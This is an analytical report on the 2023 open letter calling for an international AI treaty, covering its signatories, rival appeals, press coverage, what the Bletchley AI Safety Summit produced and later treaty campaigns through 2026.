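Marcus and Selman seem to have signed for nearly opposite reasons. Selman thought that ChatGPT already reasoned and made decisions better than most people, and he wanted countries to control such systems before companies released stronger ones. Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, doubted that anyone would ever build trustworthy AI without deep international collaboration. People with either view could support a treaty, which helps explain how the organisers assembled the list. The two men might have found it harder to agree on which models a treaty should forbid.

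The other names were Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Eleanor "Nell" Watson of the European Responsible AI Office; and Ramana Kumar, a former DeepMind researcher. The group was narrower than the "historic coalition" of leaders from business, policy, academia and industry that the organisers described in the release. Tegmark, Krakovna and Tallinn had all co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter in March. None of the 12 was listed as a serving minister or official, although the letter called on governments to act.

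### Other appeals in the same week

*Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) describes "a busy couple of weeks in AI", in which the United Nations launched its own initiative and Biden signed his executive order on 30 October, the same day as the letter. LBC's *Global representatives gather for Rishi Sunak’s AI safety summit* reported that the conflict in the Middle East had taken up world leaders' attention since Sunak first announced his plans for the summit.

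More than 100 organisations and individuals published another open letter to Sunak that same Monday. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and trade union confederations representing tens of millions of workers. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) sets out their complaint that the government had shut out the people AI was already harming, for instance by getting them fired or unfairly profiling them for loans, and had concentrated on "speculation" about existential risks. The signatories asked for those people to be included as equals.

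Although addressed to Sunak, this letter attacked the premise of the AI Treaty letter. Part of it was overstated, because the guest list included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and Mozilla's foundation, all of which work on present-day harms. The unions had a better case, since no trade union was on the list. The treaty campaign suffered from the comparison in any event, because a journalist with room for one protest letter had an obvious reason to choose the one from organisations with millions of members.

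On 31 October a group of Chinese and Western scientists released a statement from a meeting held earlier that month at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists 19 signatories, including Bengio, Zeng and Tegmark, who had also signed the AI Treaty letter. They recommended that governments:

- require developers to register models above a certain level of capability
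- monitor large data centres and require independent audits
- define "red lines" and shut down any system that crosses them, including all its copies

They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They wanted an international "coordination process" but did not propose a treaty or a cap on compute.

The Ditchley group had more Chinese support. Its conveners included Andrew Yao, another Turing Award winner, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu. Its statement showed that scientists from both countries could agree on a text, which helped the general case for a treaty. But the statement also gave ministers an easier option, because a government could adopt most of its recommendations through domestic law and correctly say that it was following Bengio's advice.

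The proposal closest to the campaign's own came from Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil. Wasil had been one of three people due to help spread Bilge's forecasts, and Miotti worked at both Leahy's company and ControlAI. In *Taking control* (2023), they called for an international body, MAGIC, with the exclusive right to do critical research on frontier AI. They wanted to forbid everyone else from training models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and to make companies below that cap prove that certain risky projects were safe before starting them. They rejected voluntary commitments, partly because these let a company continue until an auditor finds something dangerous.

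They also wrote a treaty, which Wasil shared in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* around the opening of the summit on 1 November. The treaty set thresholds of 10²¹ FLOP for regulation and 10²⁴ FLOP for a ban. It would enter into force after only two countries had ratified it, and any member could leave with six months' notice. Two willing governments could therefore start without waiting for the rest, but a cap that bound only two countries would do little to stop a company from training its model in a third. The AI Treaty letter avoided this choice by leaving such details to the working group.

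Miotti and Wasil would call the summit's result "adequate" if governments acknowledged the risk of extinction, agreed in principle to limit the scaling of AI, and made an international regime a priority. An "excellent" result would include concrete limits. The AI Treaty working group would have mostly met the "adequate" standard. Sunak's own aims, a statement on risks and an expert panel, would not have met it even if he had achieved both.

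## Publicising the letter, and what followed

### Launch week

The organisers announced the letter on Monday 30 October 2023 in a press release datelined London, which they sent through PRWeb, a paid distribution service. Bilge was the only media contact. The release's statement by Geoffrey Odlum, the former diplomat, contains several typing errors, including "Convwntin" for "Convention" and, twice, "treat" for "treaty". A press officer would probably have caught these, but the campaign hadn't budgeted for one.

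Paid distribution mostly produces copies of a release rather than reporting. For example, a site called Content Engine reprinted PR Newswire's text on 31 October. The same page now also promotes a Nasdaq notice and an item from Marquis Who's Who.

Actual reporting was scarce. One newspaper covered the letter on the eve of the summit, and AITopics, an aggregator of AI news, kept a copy. The journalist wrote that "over half" of AI researchers saw a more than 10% chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe. AI Impacts' survey had found 48%, which the organisers rounded up to "half", so two small exaggerations turned a minority into a majority. The figure isn't in the release, so the journalist presumably took it from the letter.

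In the same week, the Future of Life Institute published its newsletter, *Everyone's (Finally) Talking About AI Safety*, which had more than 41,000 subscribers. One sentence in it mentioned the campaign, saying that a letter calling for a treaty "has been circulating" and that leading experts had signed it. The sentence didn't name Bilge or describe any of the letter's proposals. The institute gave more space to its own new letter, written with the campaign group Encode Justice, which asked American lawmakers to create a licensing system for AI. The mention was modest help from an organisation that three of the 12 listed signatories had co-founded, though the newsletter's audience was still large for a student's project.

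On 1 November, as the summit opened, a user called Loppukilpailija posted the letter on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a popular subject. The Nonlinear Library, which uses text-to-speech software to turn forum posts into audio, also released a version of *Urging an International AI Treaty*. LessWrong's readers were already among the people most worried about AI, so the post might add signatures but was unlikely to reach many ministers.

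The organisers were still looking for signatures two months later. In *Why I Signed the AI Treaty Open Letter*, a blog post of 6 January 2024, Jonathan Mann argued that a technology that could relieve so much suffering justifies some risk, provided people understand what they are risking. He is almost certainly the cybersecurity architect on Bilge's team, since his blog covers forecasting and mentions Samotsvety. His subtitle urged readers to consider signing too, but he did not mention compute limits, the laboratory or the commission. The only comment on the post came from someone who had already signed.

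No other news report on the letter from that period has turned up. Some coverage may have disappeared since, but if many newspapers had covered a letter signed by Yoshua Bengio, in a week when reporters were looking for AI stories, more of their reports should still be findable.

### How the release differed from the letter

The organisers simplified their proposals for the press, and some of the changes affected the substance.

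| | Open letter | Press release |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | A limit on each model, with a procedure to lower it | A limit on each model |
| CERN for AI Safety | Safety research and safe AI development | Safety only |
| Safe APIs | Included | Left out |
| Working group | No mention of the summit in a copy from April 2024 | To be set up at the summit |
| Evidence of concern | AI researchers' estimates of catastrophe | An opinion poll in nine countries |

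The treaty described in the release is a worse deal for a country without large AI companies, because the country would lose both its share in a laboratory that develops AI and its access to safe models. The organisers still list "the benefits of AI for all" as an aim, but they don't explain how the treaty would provide them. They probably cut the APIs because the idea takes a paragraph to explain.

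The poll was a shrewd choice for a British summit because a UK government body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, had commissioned it. According to the release, most people in each of the nine countries worried about whether humans could control future AI systems, and about criminals or terrorists using AI for cyberattacks and bioweapons. But people can share these worries without wanting a treaty. ControlAI had a more relevant result that week. Its YouGov poll had found a "decisive majority" of British voters in favour of government regulation of AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, but that question was about domestic policy, so it didn't measure support for a treaty either.

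The summit may be missing from the April 2024 copy of the letter because the organisers removed the reference afterwards, or because they only ever mentioned it in the press release. Either would have been sensible, since a press release needs a connection to the news, but a request with a 2 November deadline would have made the letter look out of date the next day.

### What the summit produced

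Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to a joint statement on the summit's first day, and New Zealand joined them almost a year later. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they recognised that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in their own countries, while accepting that "our approaches may differ". They also planned to meet again in 2024.

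The United States and China both signed the declaration, which was a diplomatic success. But it does not mention a treaty, a limit on training or a new institution to enforce rules. It refers five times to working through "existing" forums, nearly the opposite of what Bilge's group wanted.

At the end of the summit, Sunak (2023) announced four achievements in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*: the declaration, an international report on the science of AI, an agreement to test new models before release, and further summits in South Korea and France. The testing agreement was the most concrete, but only "like-minded governments" and companies took part.

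As far as the official documents show, nobody set up a treaty working group, which was the one thing the campaign had asked for that week. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) mentions a different AI treaty, an agreement on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law that the Council of Europe was already negotiating. Britain and other countries welcomed this work, so a government that wanted to seem open to treaties could point to that one.

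At the summit, the British government commissioned Bengio to lead the scientific report, advised by a panel of experts from the participating countries. Sunak, who chose him, thought it was too early to legislate, while Bengio had just signed a letter asking governments to start on a treaty. The two positions are compatible, since a treaty needs scientific evidence. But the report gave governments something useful to do without committing them to any limits.

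Some discussions at the summit came closer to the letter's position than the declaration did. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries from the first day, covers a session on loss of control led by Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister. Its participants thought that tighter restrictions might be suitable in the near term, or "potentially even a pause" in some aspects of frontier AI development. They added that this would work only if governments could stop bad actors from evading it, the problem that the letter's compliance commission was meant to solve.

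Yi Zeng, another of the letter's signatories, led the session on unpredictable advances in AI. His group wanted developers to test new models rigorously and in secure conditions, but its summary does not include a proposal for a treaty. The summaries of the two sessions where a treaty was most likely to come up do not include one either. The group on international cooperation set three priorities for the following year: a shared understanding of frontier AI, coordinated research and testing, and a fair distribution of the benefits. On the second day, Oliver Dowden led a discussion of priorities up to 2028. His group's conclusions, as summarised in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), are mostly about opportunities, public trust and skills.

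The chair's summary also lists "more ambitious policies" that participants left for later summits. One was that governments might, in certain circumstances, presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe, perhaps once it reached a given level of capability. Bengio said something very similar in the press release, that companies should have to show their most powerful systems are safe. But the test suggested at Bletchley would apply before a company deployed a model, whereas the letter's limit would apply before training. The summary doesn't name who suggested the test, so there is no good reason to credit the letter for it.

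Fortune (2023) called the summit "a promising start for international cooperation". Lincoln Daily News carried a Reuters report under a gloomier headline, *AI summit a start but global agreement a distant hope*. Fortune also mentioned that several Chinese academics at the summit had signed a statement asking for stricter measures than those in the declaration. This was probably the Ditchley Park statement, which had several Chinese signatories. Zeng was the only Chinese academic among the 12 people Bilge's group listed.

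### What the organisers did next

Bilge continued the work at ControlAI. In 2024 he, Andrea Miotti and others wrote *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until humanity can control it. Miotti had been working on his own treaty when Bilge launched the letter, so two of the small groups that were drafting AI treaties in 2023 had by then partly merged. Miotti revised *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* in September 2025.

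In December 2024 Bilge published an essay on two years of AI politics, subtitled "Despite early success, the situation has worsened", and predicted that it would probably get worse still. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, supported his prediction. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, governments there turned to promoting AI and exposed "deep fractures" over how to govern it. Anyone who had accepted the argument at Bletchley that stronger policies could wait for a later summit had reason to be disappointed.

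ControlAI, meanwhile, was lobbying British politicians. In February 2025 it announced, in posts that Bilge shared, that politicians from across the parties supported binding rules on dangerous AI. That September it launched a campaign to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Lobbying is slower than publishing a letter, but campaigners can ask politicians again, and voters can see who has agreed.

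The AI Treaty campaign's name was also still in use around the beginning of 2026, when Rufo Guerreschi, who leads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, listed AITreaty.org among the coalition's ten member organisations in a fundraising appeal. The coalition is named after a failed American proposal of 1946 to put nuclear technology under international control. Guerreschi's strategy is quite different from Bilge's in 2023. He thinks a treaty signed by 100 countries would be useless without the United States and China, so he is trying to persuade about a dozen people who might influence President Trump. He does not explain in the appeal what AITreaty.org contributes, and membership may involve little work.

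### Did the letter make a treaty a more normal demand?

Calls for binding international rules became more common. Twenty-five leading AI scientists warned in May 2024 that governments had done too little since Bletchley, as the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) reported. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for an international agreement on AI uses and behaviours that nobody should permit, followed in September 2025. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) reported that more than 200 people initially supported it, including Nobel laureates and world leaders. The journalist Maria Ressa announced it at a high-level UN meeting, according to the French research group CeSIA (2025).

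MIRI published its draft agreement later that year. Like TAISC, it uses compute thresholds. It would also have governments monitor large clusters of AI chips, which recalls the treaty Samotsvety assessed in 2023. The demands of 2026 varied more in scope. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) described a July declaration in Rome whose supporters wanted a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear weapons operations. In September, 21 countries and the European Commission issued a statement on mandatory testing and a possible oversight body. In October, Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reported another appeal, and those making it again included Bengio.

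The best evidence that the AI Treaty letter contributed to this is the overlap in people. The initial signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines include Connor Leahy and Luke Muehlhauser, who had signed Bilge's letter, and Siméon Campos, who had helped to organise it. Miotti also signed. People who have signed one treaty appeal probably find it easier to support the next, and an organiser who has already approached famous scientists knows whom to ask. The draft treaty, TAISC, has also had some influence on specialists, since Scholefield, Martin and Barten included it in their 2025 review of proposals. The letter contained no numbers for them to compare, so Bilge's less publicised draft treaty may prove more useful than the letter.

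Even so, most of these people would very likely have reached the same position without the letter. Zeng had called for global action at the UN in July 2023, Gary Marcus had wanted a CERN for AI since 2017, and Miotti was writing his own treaty. The scientists at Ditchley Park had also used the term "red lines" in October 2023, whereas Bilge's group had built its case around compute, so if the 2025 appeal had a predecessor from that month, it was more likely Ditchley than the letter.

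AI also changed a great deal in those three years, which could explain the growing demand for a treaty even without the campaigning. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026) connected the October 2026 appeal with recent cyberattacks that had exposed weaknesses in how developers test and contain their models. Ministers would have found those attacks much harder to ignore than an open letter in 2023.
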